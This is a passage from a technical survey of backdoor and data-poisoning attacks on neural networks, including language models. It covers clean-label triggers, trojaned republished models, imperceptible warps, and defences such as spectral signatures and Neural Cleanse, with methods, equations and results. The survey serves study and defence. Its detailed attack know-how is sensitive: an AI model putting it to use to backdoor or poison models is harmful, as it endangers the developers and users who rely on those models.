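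A poison that collides with one patched image would only help with that image and patch position. The backdoor has to work on new pictures, so Saha and colleagues optimised 100 poisons together. At every step they drew 100 source images, pasted the patch at a random place on each and paired each with the nearest available poison in feature space. They then moved every poison towards its partner. Over 5,000 steps, this spreads the poisons across the region of feature space that patched source images occupy. The optimisation took about five minutes per 100 poisons on one graphics card.

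The victim froze all of AlexNet except the last layer, which it trained to separate two ImageNet classes with 800 images each. The attacker added 100 poisoned images, about 6 per cent of the data, and the patch covered less than 2 per cent of a test image. Across ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned model misclassified an average of 56 per cent of patched source images, compared with about 1 per cent for a clean model. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 98.2 per cent.

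Hiding the trigger barely changed the attack's success rate here. Mislabelled images with a visible patch caused 58 per cent of patched images to be misclassified with 100 poisons and 78 per cent with 400, compared with 56 and 79 per cent for the hidden version. The results are similar because a frozen extractor passes only features to the head, not the pixels a reviewer sees. If a poison's features exactly match those of a patched source image, the head receives the same input and label as it would from a BadNets poison, so both have the same effect on its training.

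With more classes, the attack needed more poisons. Against a classification head for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 400 poisons gave a success rate of 36 per cent and 1,000 gave 63 per cent. In a test with 20 classes, 400 poisons succeeded on 69 per cent of patched images from one chosen source class. When the attacker used 400 poisons to cover every source class, success fell to 31 per cent, because a few hundred poisons cannot represent such varied images. Doubling the patch's width raised success in the two-class test from 56 to 88 per cent, and halving it lowered success to 37 per cent.

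### Why the extractor has to stay fixed

The poisons and the patched images share features only in the extractor that the attacker used. Saha and colleagues tested a mild departure from this setup. They made the poisons and patched images collide at the last convolutional layer, which the victim kept frozen, and varied how many later layers the victim retrained. The model misclassified 50 per cent of patched images when the victim retrained only the final layer, and 35 per cent when the victim retrained all three layers above the convolutional ones. Although the collision was intact, the extra retrained layers could separate some of the poisons from the patched images using the small differences that remained.

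If the victim trains every layer, training can undo the collision, as with ordinary feature collision. The network then has no other way to learn the backdoor, because hidden-trigger poisons don't contain the patch. Once the network separates the poisons from the patched source images, they are just slightly noisy pictures with correct labels. BadNets poisons do contain the patch, so a network can learn it from the pixels, whatever its starting weights.

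Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated Saha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with 800 poisons and a frozen AlexNet variant, and the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. In their benchmark, which allowed only 25 poisons and half the pixel change, it succeeded 10 per cent of the time with a frozen ResNet-18 and under 3 per cent when the victim trained from scratch. The drop from 69 to 10 per cent has little to do with the extractor changing, since the attacker knew the extractor and it stayed fixed.

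### What Sleeper Agent pays to drop that condition

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the hidden patch but replaced feature collision with gradient matching. In *Witches' Brew*, the poisons' gradient imitates the gradient of one mislabelled target image. Here it imitates the average over many patched source images, all with the base-class label:

∇A = (1/K) Σₖ ∇L(patched source image k, base class).

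Every layer of the victim model should then learn from the poisons what it would have learned from K BadNets images, even though the patch does not appear in the training data.

On its own, this fooled the victim model on only 34 per cent of patched source images, in a test with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, changes of up to 16 levels and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Souri and colleagues added two steps.

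Base images with the largest training gradients have the most influence on the network, and choosing these instead of random ones raised success to 63 per cent. Poisons fitted to a clean network may stop working once a network has trained on them, and retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data while crafting the poisons lets the attacker correct for this. Retraining four times raised success to 59 per cent with randomly chosen base images and to 85 per cent with those chosen by gradient.

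The main drawback is the compute that retraining takes. Each surrogate trained for 40 epochs, so one initial run and four retrainings come to 200 epochs, compared with 80 for each victim. On ImageNet the attacker started from a public network and retrained it twice for 80 epochs, twice as much training as the victim did. This takes far less compute than MetaPoison, but it loses one advantage of gradient matching, which needed only one trained surrogate. The attacker also needs the victim's training set, or something close to it.

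| Setting, training from scratch | Poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same design as the surrogate | 50 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, same design as the surrogate | 100 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, same design as the surrogate | 500 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, one surrogate of another design | 500 | about 30% |
| CIFAR-10, four surrogates of other designs | 500 | 54% |
| ImageNet, same design as the surrogate | 500 | 44% |

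The ImageNet poisons were 0.05 per cent of the dataset but more than a third of the base class. The attack worked on nearly every patched image for some pairs of classes and on very few for others. With the same 16-level limit on pixel changes and 500 CIFAR-10 poisons, Turner and colleagues' attack and Hidden Trigger each had an average success rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for Sleeper Agent.

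How well the attack hides depends on the limit on pixel changes, here 16 levels. Souri and colleagues tested smaller changes because, in work by Nguyen and Tran, people were good at spotting poisoned images. The attack's success rate fell to 56 per cent at 10 levels and 37 per cent at 8. An attacker who expects careful reviewers has to accept a weaker backdoor or add more poisoned images.

The table compares the three attacks with BadNets.

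| Attack | Computation | What a reviewer can see | Control of labels | Victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Almost none | A patch and a wrong label | Needed | From scratch or fine-tuning |
| Patch on altered content | Gradient steps on an existing network | A patch, possibly faint, and slight distortion | Not needed | From scratch |
| Hidden Trigger | Minutes of gradient steps on the victim's extractor | Slight distortion | Not needed | Frozen extractor |
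| Sleeper Agent | Several training runs | Slight distortion | Not needed | From scratch |

### A checkerboard that needs no computation

*HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than mislabelled ones. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an exception, which uses a fixed trigger again. The attacker brightens and darkens alternate pixels by 10 levels, in a chessboard pattern, on a few correctly labelled base-class images.

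The pattern comes from a short calculation. Yang and colleagues wanted the bounded pattern δ that stands out most from the natural variation between images, measured by

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance of natural images. This is large when δ points in a direction in which images hardly vary. Estimating Σ requires data, so they assumed only that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. For a pattern g with values between −1 and 1, the problem then becomes, in essence, to maximise the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all pairs of pixels that touch along a side. No term can exceed 4, and a checkerboard makes every term equal 4.

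| Dataset | Poisons | Share of the dataset | Share of the base class | Pixel limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10 levels | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 levels | 96% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 10 levels | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16 levels | 84% |

These rates cover images from every other class, which is harder than attacking a single source class as Sleeper Agent does. The victim models were trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a single poison gave a rate of 74 per cent. Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second, whereas most of the optimised attacks took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

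This seems to contradict the toy model, which learns nothing from a correctly labelled poison. The toy model treats a score of +1 as perfect, but the usual classifier loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident. A correctly labelled poison therefore still gives the trigger a little weight, which is probably enough for a pattern that stands out this strongly.

The attack's success depends heavily on the pattern. With the same 20 poisons, random noise succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time and a checkerboard of two-pixel squares 34 per cent. Vertical stripes succeeded 84 per cent of the time and horizontal stripes 58 per cent. The calculation gives both kinds of stripe the same rating, so it captures only part of what makes a pattern easy for a network to learn.

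The checkerboard compares best with older attacks at these small budgets. With 20 CIFAR-10 poisons and a 10-level limit, Turner and colleagues' attack, Sleeper Agent and *Narcissus* (2022) all had success rates below 1 per cent. *Narcissus*, which optimises a single trigger using examples of the base class, had reported strong results with 0.05 per cent of the training data or less. With 500 poisons and each attack's own published settings, several older methods passed 90 per cent, including SIG, which just adds a fixed wave pattern. Sleeper Agent reached 61 per cent and Turner and colleagues' attack reached 23 per cent. On IN-100, BAAT beat the checkerboard with 93 per cent, but it edits the content of the picture much more heavily.

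The attacker also has to poison a larger share of the base class when the images are large. On IN-100 the share is 40 per cent, and lowering the number of poisons from 520 to 460 cut success from 84 to 59 per cent. Small transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were harder to poison too, with success rates of 36 and 50 per cent for 20 poisons.

Unlike Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, this attack leaves the trigger in every poison. A casual reviewer may miss a grid of single pixels, but natural photographs contain very little of that pattern, so an inspector who suspects it should be able to measure it directly. Blurring the inputs nearly disabled the default trigger on CIFAR-10, although using two-pixel squares and 100 poisons restored much of the effect. The attacker must also add the grid to the test image pixel by pixel, which is easy with an uploaded file but hardly possible with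 a road sign.

### Beyond photographs

Researchers are extending clean-label backdoors to other kinds of data. *Mirage* (2026) attacks systems that detect objects in laser scans, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) places the trigger in the latent space of an image generator that produces training images.

A trigger is harder to hide in text than in an image, because an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can change a pixel's brightness. The trigger has to fit the sentence without distorting its meaning, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) names as the main difficulty. Keeping the labels correct causes the same problem in text as in images, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*.

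*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to the pre-training of language models. The attacker wants the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. The attacker uses an existing language model to compute the gradient that this secret text would produce, then optimises other sequences of tokens to produce a similar gradient. The attacker adds only these sequences to the training data, because if the secret text were included, the developer could block the response by preventing the model from repeating training text word for word.

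## What does an attacker gain by controlling the training itself?

In most of the attacks described so far, the victim trains the model, and the attacker has to hope that it will learn the intended mistake from a few altered examples. In outsourced training, the attacker trains the model. According to Cinà and colleagues, the victim typically sends a dataset and a description of the model, including its architecture and when to stop training, then tests the finished model's accuracy.

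Controlling the training removes most of the difficulties that the earlier heuristics were designed to get around. The victim never sees the altered copy of the data, so the attacker can alter a third of the images and use plainly wrong labels. The attacker also knows the architecture, so they don't need to craft poisons on surrogate models and hope that they transfer.

A targeted attack becomes almost trivial, because the attacker can train the model on the target photograph with the wrong label until the model memorises it. Cinà and colleagues note that research on targeted attacks has kept to the other two settings, perhaps because this one is so easy.

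### Passing the accuracy test

The model still has to do well on clean test data that the attacker has never seen. Suppose the victim expects 95 per cent accuracy and tests on 1,000 images. Chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, so the victim would probably miss a one-point drop but notice a ten-point one. An indiscriminate attack small enough to go unnoticed would make the model misclassify only about one more input in a hundred, so the attacker would gain little. A backdoor can make the model misclassify every input that carries the trigger without affecting any of the test images.

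An attacker can also do harm that average accuracy doesn't measure. The sponge attacks mentioned earlier are one example, and Cinà and colleagues also point to attacks on fairness. If 2 per cent of the test images come from one group, a model that gets half of those wrong loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Fewer poisons, or none

In the earlier toy model of a backdoor, the attack works if training gives the trigger a weight v above 1, which takes more poisons than the penalty λ when the attacker only supplies data. An attacker who runs the training can multiply the loss on the m poisons by a factor k, so that training minimises

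km(v − 2)² + λv²,

which gives

v = 2km / (km + λ).

With λ = 50 and k = 100, a single poison gives v = 1.33, as much as 100 poisons of normal weight. An attacker who writes v directly into the finished model needs no poisons and can choose any value. At v = 8, the trigger works at more than an eighth of its full strength, whereas an attacker who only supplied data could never get below half. The accuracy test still limits v, because if v were very large, ordinary images that faintly resemble the trigger would set off the backdoor.

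A real network has no single weight for the trigger, so changing the weights directly takes more skill than this, but it is possible. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an attack that does not retrain the model on poisoned data. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, cite a 2024 attack by Li and colleagues that put a backdoor into a language model with as few as 15 samples. They also cite work by Hong and colleagues, who changed a network's parameters by hand and avoided the sharp curvature in the loss that some researchers associate with backdoors.

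### Altering a published model without its data

An attacker can also start from a model that someone else has trained and published. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who downloads a public network, adds a backdoor and republishes it. The attacker doesn't have the training data, which publishers often keep private, and wants to avoid repeating training that may have taken weeks or months.

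The attacker first chooses any shape for the trigger, such as a small logo in a corner. They then pick a neuron in a middle layer that has strong connections to the layer before it, and use gradient descent to adjust the colours of the pixels inside the shape until that neuron responds as strongly as possible. In a face recognition network, this raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107.

BadNets needed no such optimisation because its attacker could train the whole network to respond to any patch. Here the attacker retrains only the last few layers. An arbitrary logo changes many neurons slightly, so retraining would have to enlarge many weights to turn those changes into a wrong answer, and this would make ordinary predictions less accurate. If the trigger strongly excites one neuron, retraining only has to create a strong connection from that neuron to the chosen answer.

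Next, the attacker builds substitute training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average face and changes the pixels until the network names that person with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it works as a training example because the network already recognises it as that person. The attacker then retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of pictures, in which the plain picture keeps its own name and the copy with the trigger gets the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

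The attack depends heavily on the substitute data. When Liu and colleagues instead retrained the network on public photographs carrying the trigger, the attack worked on 99 per cent of those photographs but only 36 per cent of faces from the original training set. The network had learned those faces too well for small changes to override them. The attack also depends on the choice of an inner neuron, since a trigger tuned to one worked on 100 per cent of the original faces, compared with 18.7 per cent for a trigger tuned to excite the impersonated person's output directly.

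Liu and colleagues ran the attacks on a laptop. The table gives the success rate on inputs from the model's original dataset and on inputs from other sources.

| Model | Fall in clean accuracy | Success, original data | Success, other data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
| Speech recognition | 3 points | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Age recognition | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
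| Sentence attitude | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% | under 2 hours |

The attacker spends nearly all the time making substitute data, because every possible answer needs some. Liu and colleagues write that a day is enough even for a very complex model, but their own timings for face recognition add up to more than three and a half days. That is still very little time for a network with 15 million neurons, and a graphics card would presumably be faster than the laptop they used.

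The trigger is fairly easy to see. A square covering 7 per cent of the picture worked on 98.8 per cent of the original faces when opaque, but on only 36.2 per cent when 70 per cent transparent. In a driving simulator, the trigger was a roadside billboard that made the car turn right and leave the track.

A fall in accuracy of two or three points could put off a victim who compares several models. Liu and colleagues avoided this drop by adding the public benchmark data to the retraining data. Their altered copy of VGG16, a well-known image network, scored 2.7 points higher than the original on that benchmark, and the trigger worked at least 99 per cent of the time. The higher score came from overfitting, so the model was not necessarily better on new pictures, but someone choosing a download by its benchmark score would have picked the backdoored copy. The accuracy test is only useful if the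 victim runs it on private data.

### A backdoor for a class that the model does not have yet

If a victim replaces the last layer when fine-tuning, the trigger can still cause errors, but the attacker can no longer choose the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last two layers of their altered age recognition network to recognise gender. The new network scored 76.2 per cent on ordinary faces and 56.0 per cent on faces with the trigger, not far above guessing.

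In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) solved this by tying the trigger to features instead of a label. Suppose an attacker expects a company to build a face recognition system for its staff on a public network trained on celebrities. The attacker wants anyone wearing the trigger to pass as Alice, an employee with access to a laboratory, but the public network has no output for her.

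The attacker collects some pictures of Alice and temporarily retrains the network to recognise her as well. Let φ(x) be the output of an inner layer for image x, and φ_A the value that best represents Alice's pictures. The attacker first adjusts the colours of the trigger so that other people's pictures, with the trigger added, produce features close to Alice's. The attacker then changes the network's weights to minimise

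L(x, y) + γ‖φ(x with trigger) − φ_A‖²,

where L is the ordinary training loss and γ sets the balance between the two terms. Finally, the attacker puts the original output layer back, which removes Alice from the list of answers, and publishes the network.

The second term is the feature collision objective again. In feature collision, the attacker could change only the image because they didn't control the extractor. Here the attacker changes both the trigger and the extractor, so the collision can hold for any face with the trigger on it.

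When the company adds Alice to its system, it trains the last layers on its own clean photographs of her to match her features to her name. This completes the backdoor, because a stranger wearing the trigger produces nearly the same features and is also labeled as Alice. Until then, no test of the public network's outputs can reveal the backdoor, because Alice isn't one of the possible outputs.

In the experiments, the trigger was a square covering 4 per cent of the image. The attacker had 45 to 50 pictures of the target class, or three in the iris task, and no access to the victim's data. The last two columns give the victim's accuracy on clean inputs when its training started from the altered network and from a clean one.

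| Victim's task | Success | Success with one picture of the target | Accuracy, altered network | Accuracy, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks. For faces, the error rate more than tripled, from 2.6 to 8.2 per cent. A victim who had tried another network first would probably notice, but one who hadn't might accept 91.8 per cent accuracy.

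The attack also worked with pictures from unrelated sources. Phone photographs of stop signs gave a success rate of 100 per cent against a system trained on a standard set of American signs. Ten headshots of a politician from an image search gave 99.8 per cent against a system trained on video frames. An attacker who can't predict which person will matter can plant several backdoors at once, but the success rate fell to 60 per cent with nine politicians.

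### Spending the saving on stealth

An attacker who no longer has to limit the number of poisoned examples can make the trigger harder to see. This matters mainly once the model is in use, when a guard or a moderator might look at the input.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces the patch with a slight warp of the whole image. The attacker lays a coarse 4 by 4 grid of points over the image, gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel. The attacker draws these shifts once and applies the same warp to every image. People are poor at noticing that the shapes in an image have moved slightly, though they easily notice something that doesn't belong there.

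Training only on ordinary and warped images produced a working backdoor, but the network learned to recognise small pixel artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. This made the backdoor easier to find by inspecting the model. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a third kind of example. Each time the program draws an image, it has a 70 per cent chance of leaving the image unchanged, a 10 per cent chance of applying the secret warp and the wrong label, and a 20 per cent chance of applying a randomly altered version of the warp and keeping the correct label. The network can separate the last two groups only by learning the secret warp.

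Someone who only supplied data could in principle prepare the same mixture, but would have to alter 30 per cent of the training set. An attacker who runs the training can alter that much without anyone noticing.

On four datasets, the secret warp worked on 98.8 to 99.9 per cent of test images. On CIFAR-10, the network still classified 93.6 per cent of images with other warps correctly, against 94.2 per cent of clean ones. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 48 still set off the backdoor. Attacking a real object would be harder, because the attacker would have to bend a road sign, for example, by the right amount.

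They also explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 25 ordinary and 25 altered pictures of traffic signs. People got 28 per cent of the answers wrong for warped images, compared with at most 7.7 per cent for four older kinds of trigger. The altered signs that people identified most often included a round one that was no longer quite round.

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, went further and had a second network, the generator, produce a different faint pattern for every image. With f for the classifier and T(x) for the image with its pattern, the classifier minimises

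½ L(f(x), correct label) + ½ L(f(T(x)), attacker's label),

while the generator minimises the second loss alone. No pixel may change by more than 0.005. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 levels out of 255, far below the 8 or 16 levels that most clean-label attacks use.

This is a bilevel problem again, because the best pattern depends on the classifier and the best classifier depends on the pattern. Cinà and colleagues call it computationally demanding, but Doan and colleagues report that training took about as long as it did for WaNet.

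The two accounts are compatible. Training a generator takes much more work than pasting a patch, but the attacker sets the model's parameters directly and so avoids the repeated training runs of the exact attacks. For the first 50 epochs, the program trains the classifier and the generator together, and after each epoch it updates the patterns that the classifier sees. It then freezes the generator and keeps training the classifier alone.

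The attack succeeded on 100 per cent of images in all four datasets, with clean accuracy at least as high as WaNet's. In a repeat of the sorting test, people got 50.4 per cent of the answers wrong, about the rate expected from guessing. The published figures for the older attacks are identical to Nguyen and Tran's, so the comparison probably involves two different groups of people. Still, a result this close to chance leaves little doubt that the patterns are invisible.

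This makes the backdoor harder to use, because the generator has to process each input before the model sees it. The attacker can do that with an uploaded file but not with a physical sticker. An ordinary image file also stores only whole brightness levels, so saving the picture would round away or distort most of the pattern, which may weaken the attack.

### When the victim trains the model further

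A victim who downloads a network and fine-tunes it on clean data might accidentally remove the backdoor. In the toy model, fine-tuning barely weakens the backdoor, because only the penalty on large weights reduces v. If each training step shrinks v by one part in a million, v takes about 690,000 steps to halve. But in a real network, the trigger's signal passes through weights that ordinary images also use, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

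Yao and colleagues measured this with a backdoor in the fourteenth of 16 layers. It worked as long as the victim froze the first 14 layers, but the success rate fell to zero if the victim retrained any of them. The attacker tries to prevent this by recommending in the model's instructions which layers to freeze, as honest publishers also do. A backdoor in an earlier layer would survive more retraining, but Yao and colleagues found that it succeeded much less often, at least with the data and computing power they had.

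Training every layer is therefore a good precaution, but it can reduce accuracy. Victims often start from a public network because they have little data, and in the same experiment accuracy fell as the victim trained more layers on a fixed dataset. Training every layer also doesn't remove every backdoor. The attack in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) started with a lower success rate, 38.2 per cent, and still succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time after the victim had also trained the convolutional layers. In that case the extra training raised clean accuracy from 91.6 to 95.2 per cent, so its effect on accuracy depends on the task and the data.

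These results come from small image classifiers. In the language model studies discussed earlier, the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in 2025 did not survive post-training, but the 2026 backdoor by Hu and colleagues did.

Both groups poisoned only the data. An attacker who controls the training can do everything they did, so Hu and colleagues' success applies to outsourced training too. The failure of the gibberish backdoors is less reassuring in that setting, because the attacker could fine-tune trial copies on clean data and publish a version whose backdoor survives.

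### Who is in a position to do this

A contractor who trains a model for a client has the most control, but is identifiable and risks their reputation. Cinà and colleagues also consider an outsider who intercepts the exchange and tampers with the training. Republishing an altered network is easier, since it requires no contract and no access to the victim. The hard part is getting people to choose the altered copy over the original, which is why the inflated benchmark score matters. The attacker can instead replace a file that people already trust, for example by breaking into the server that hosts it or changing the link to it.

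Hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads data and a company trains the model on its own machines, is closest to the original idea of outsourced training. As Cinà and colleagues note, the customer may receive only an online service that answers queries, and so can't inspect the weights or retrain any layers. Because the host trains last, a backdoor would not have to survive further training. The attacker would have to be the host, an insider or someone who had broken into the host's systems.

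Customers can misuse the same services by uploading poisoned data themselves, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-turbo. A customer who then built a product on the poisoned model would put the product's users at risk, and those users may not know which model it runs on or who fine-tuned it.

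## Which defences catch these attacks, and how far can they be trusted?

The shortcuts that save an attacker computation also leave traces. A feature-collision poison has the features of one class and the label of another, and all the poisons in a BadNets-style attack carry the same patch. Most defences look for only one kind of trace, so a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another. The available defences also depend on who trains the model, because a victim who outsources training has only the finished model and cannot examine the data.

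### Checking an example against its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter for collision poisons. The defender runs the whole training set through a feature extractor and finds, for each example, the k other examples with the closest features. If the example's label is not the most common one among those k, the defender discards the example before training. Some of the defences against BetaPoisoning use the same idea.

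Suppose an attacker has altered five frog pictures so that their features nearly match those of one airplane. With k = 50, each poison's nearest neighbours are the four other poisons, labelled "frog", and 46 airplanes. Most of the neighbours are airplanes, so the filter removes the poison. With 30 poisons, each has 29 neighbours labelled "frog" and only 21 airplanes, so the filter keeps them all. Raising k to 100 fixes this, because each poison then has 71 airplanes among its neighbours and still only 29 pictures labelled "frog".

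In general, k should be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender does not know that number but can choose a large k to be safe. If k is too large, however, the neighbourhood of a genuine airplane includes all the other airplanes and many images from other classes, and the filter starts to discard airplanes. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the number of examples per class.

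No choice of k helps if the poisons outnumber the genuine airplane images. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision did best with 250 poisons among 2,500 images. A typical class also had about 250 images, so the filter would probably work poorly there.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, with k = 5,000, the neighbour filter removed 799 of 800 feature collision poisons and 0.6 per cent of the clean images. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from their class average, caught only half of the poisons. Against Convex Polytope, the neighbour filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3 per cent of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering. But the attacker had only 50 poisons per attack in the first test and five in the second, and the defender computed the features with a network trained on clean data.

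The filter worked less well when the target's class had under 70 per cent as many examples as the others, because there were too few genuine neighbours to outvote the poisons. Duplicating the small class's examples until the classes were equal in size solved this.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) ran a later, harder test in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They attacked a frozen extractor with Bullseye Polytope, poisoning 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. The neighbour filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 100 to 75 per cent. One possible reason is the number of poisons, about 500. Another is that Bullseye Polytope needs only the average of the poisons to match the target, so a single poison can lie further from the target's class.

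### Looking for a direction that the poisons share

A network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so the poisons in the class the attacker chose have features that the genuine images lack. These features all point in the same direction.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the feature vector of every example in one of the later layers. For each class, the defender subtracts the average vector and finds the direction v along which the remainder varies most. Each example then gets the score

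((φ(x) − class average) · v)².

The defender discards the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest. The number discarded is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons expected.

This should work when the poisons make up a large enough share of the class and their features lie far enough from those of genuine images. Suppose the features of genuine images have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the poisons make up a share ε of the class, with their average a distance D from the genuine average. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. If D is 10 and ε is 10 per cent, this adds 9, and the direction stands out clearly. If ε is 0.1 per cent, it adds only about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

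Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. This guarantee requires a gap of at least 7.7 standard deviations for a class with 10 per cent poisons, and at least 24.5 for one with 1 per cent. The method can still succeed with a smaller gap.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In the main runs, the filter often removed every poisoned image and never left more than 57. Networks trained on the filtered data misclassified triggered images at most about one percentage point more often than clean networks did. The run that left 57 had the weakest backdoor, which had worked on only 74 per cent of triggered images. The filter depends on the network having learned the trigger, and the same calculation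 on raw pixels found nothing.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start from a network trained on the suspect data. They take the outputs of its last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per example and split each class into two clusters. The clustering always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. A quick way to check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poisoned examples usually split 85 to 15.

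A more reliable check is to train another network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, they are probably stop signs that an attacker has relabelled.

The clustering separated poisons from clean examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy on digits and 100 per cent on both traffic signs and film reviews. In the film reviews, the attacker had added the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. A list of the most typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. Restoring the poisons' correct labels and training the network further removes the backdoor. On digits this took 14 epochs, compared with 80 to train a new network.

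In these tests, poisons made up at least 10 per cent of the class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

Both methods have trouble with poisons that carry correct labels. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, telling the defender which class contained the 100 poisons and letting the filter remove 135 images. The filter removed no poisons for most pairs of classes, and about half in the best case. Saha and colleagues think the features of their poisons were too close to those of the genuine images.

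Geiping and colleagues put a small visible patch on 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the class that the attacker wanted the model to assign to patched images. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering lowered the attack's success rate by more than about a percentage point, and in most cases the rate rose. But the poisons made up half of their class, so they were no longer a minority that a filter could pick out. Spectral signatures also cut clean accuracy from 92 to 77 per cent. If the filter discarded one and a half times the number of poisons from every class, as the published algorithm does, it removed 3,750 of the 5,000 images in each class, which would explain the fall.

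However, both methods lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate on a frozen extractor from 100 per cent to zero. Neither was designed for collision attacks, but hundreds of poisons gathered around one target are easy to find.

### Code and language models

Researchers have applied these filters to models that read or write program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines spectral signatures as a defence against code-model attacks that all had a 100 per cent success rate, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who found that the method had a high detection rate for fixed triggers in simple code models. The paper applies the method to CodeT5, a larger model, by representing each sample as 768 numbers from the last hidden layer. Versions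 for code also compare samples with several of the strongest directions instead of only the strongest, presumably because that one can reflect ordinary differences between programs.

The training data of a model that generates text is not divided into a few classes that a defence can search one at a time, so the defence has to pick the poisons out of the whole dataset. This makes the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues very hard to find. They made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If they made up the same share of the examples, the condition that Tran and colleagues derived would require a gap of more than 1,900 standard deviations between poisoned and clean examples. A filter might still find the documents by some other sign, such as their long runs of gibberish, but a poison written in ordinary prose would not contain any.

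### When the victim has only the model

A victim of outsourced training cannot use any of these filters, because the attacker keeps the altered data and the victim has only the clean data it sent out. The victim can still examine the model, where a fixed trigger also leaves a trace because one small pattern changes the model's answer on almost any input.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for such a pattern using the model and some clean images. For each class y, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all images to y. They write an image with the patch as

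x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

where Δ holds the colours of the patch and m, the mask, has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. With m = 0 the pixel stays as it was, and with m = 1 the patch replaces it. Gradient descent on m and Δ then minimises

L(f(x′), y) + λ · (sum of m),

so that the patch works but covers as little as possible. The program raises or lowers λ as it goes, to keep the patch effective on more than 99 per cent of the images.

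Every class has such a patch, but without a backdoor it has to be large, so the defender compares patch sizes across classes. Suppose the median size is 80 pixels and the median distance from the median is 10, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.8 if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class that needs only 12 pixels is (80 − 12) / 14.8 = 4.6 standard deviations below the median. Wang and colleagues treat more than 2 standard deviations below as a sign of a backdoor.

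All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. Four of the backdoored models were made with the BadNets method, and the other two were face recognition models that Liu and colleagues had altered without the original training data. The search also wrongly flagged some clean classes, including 23 of the 1,283 in one face recognition model.

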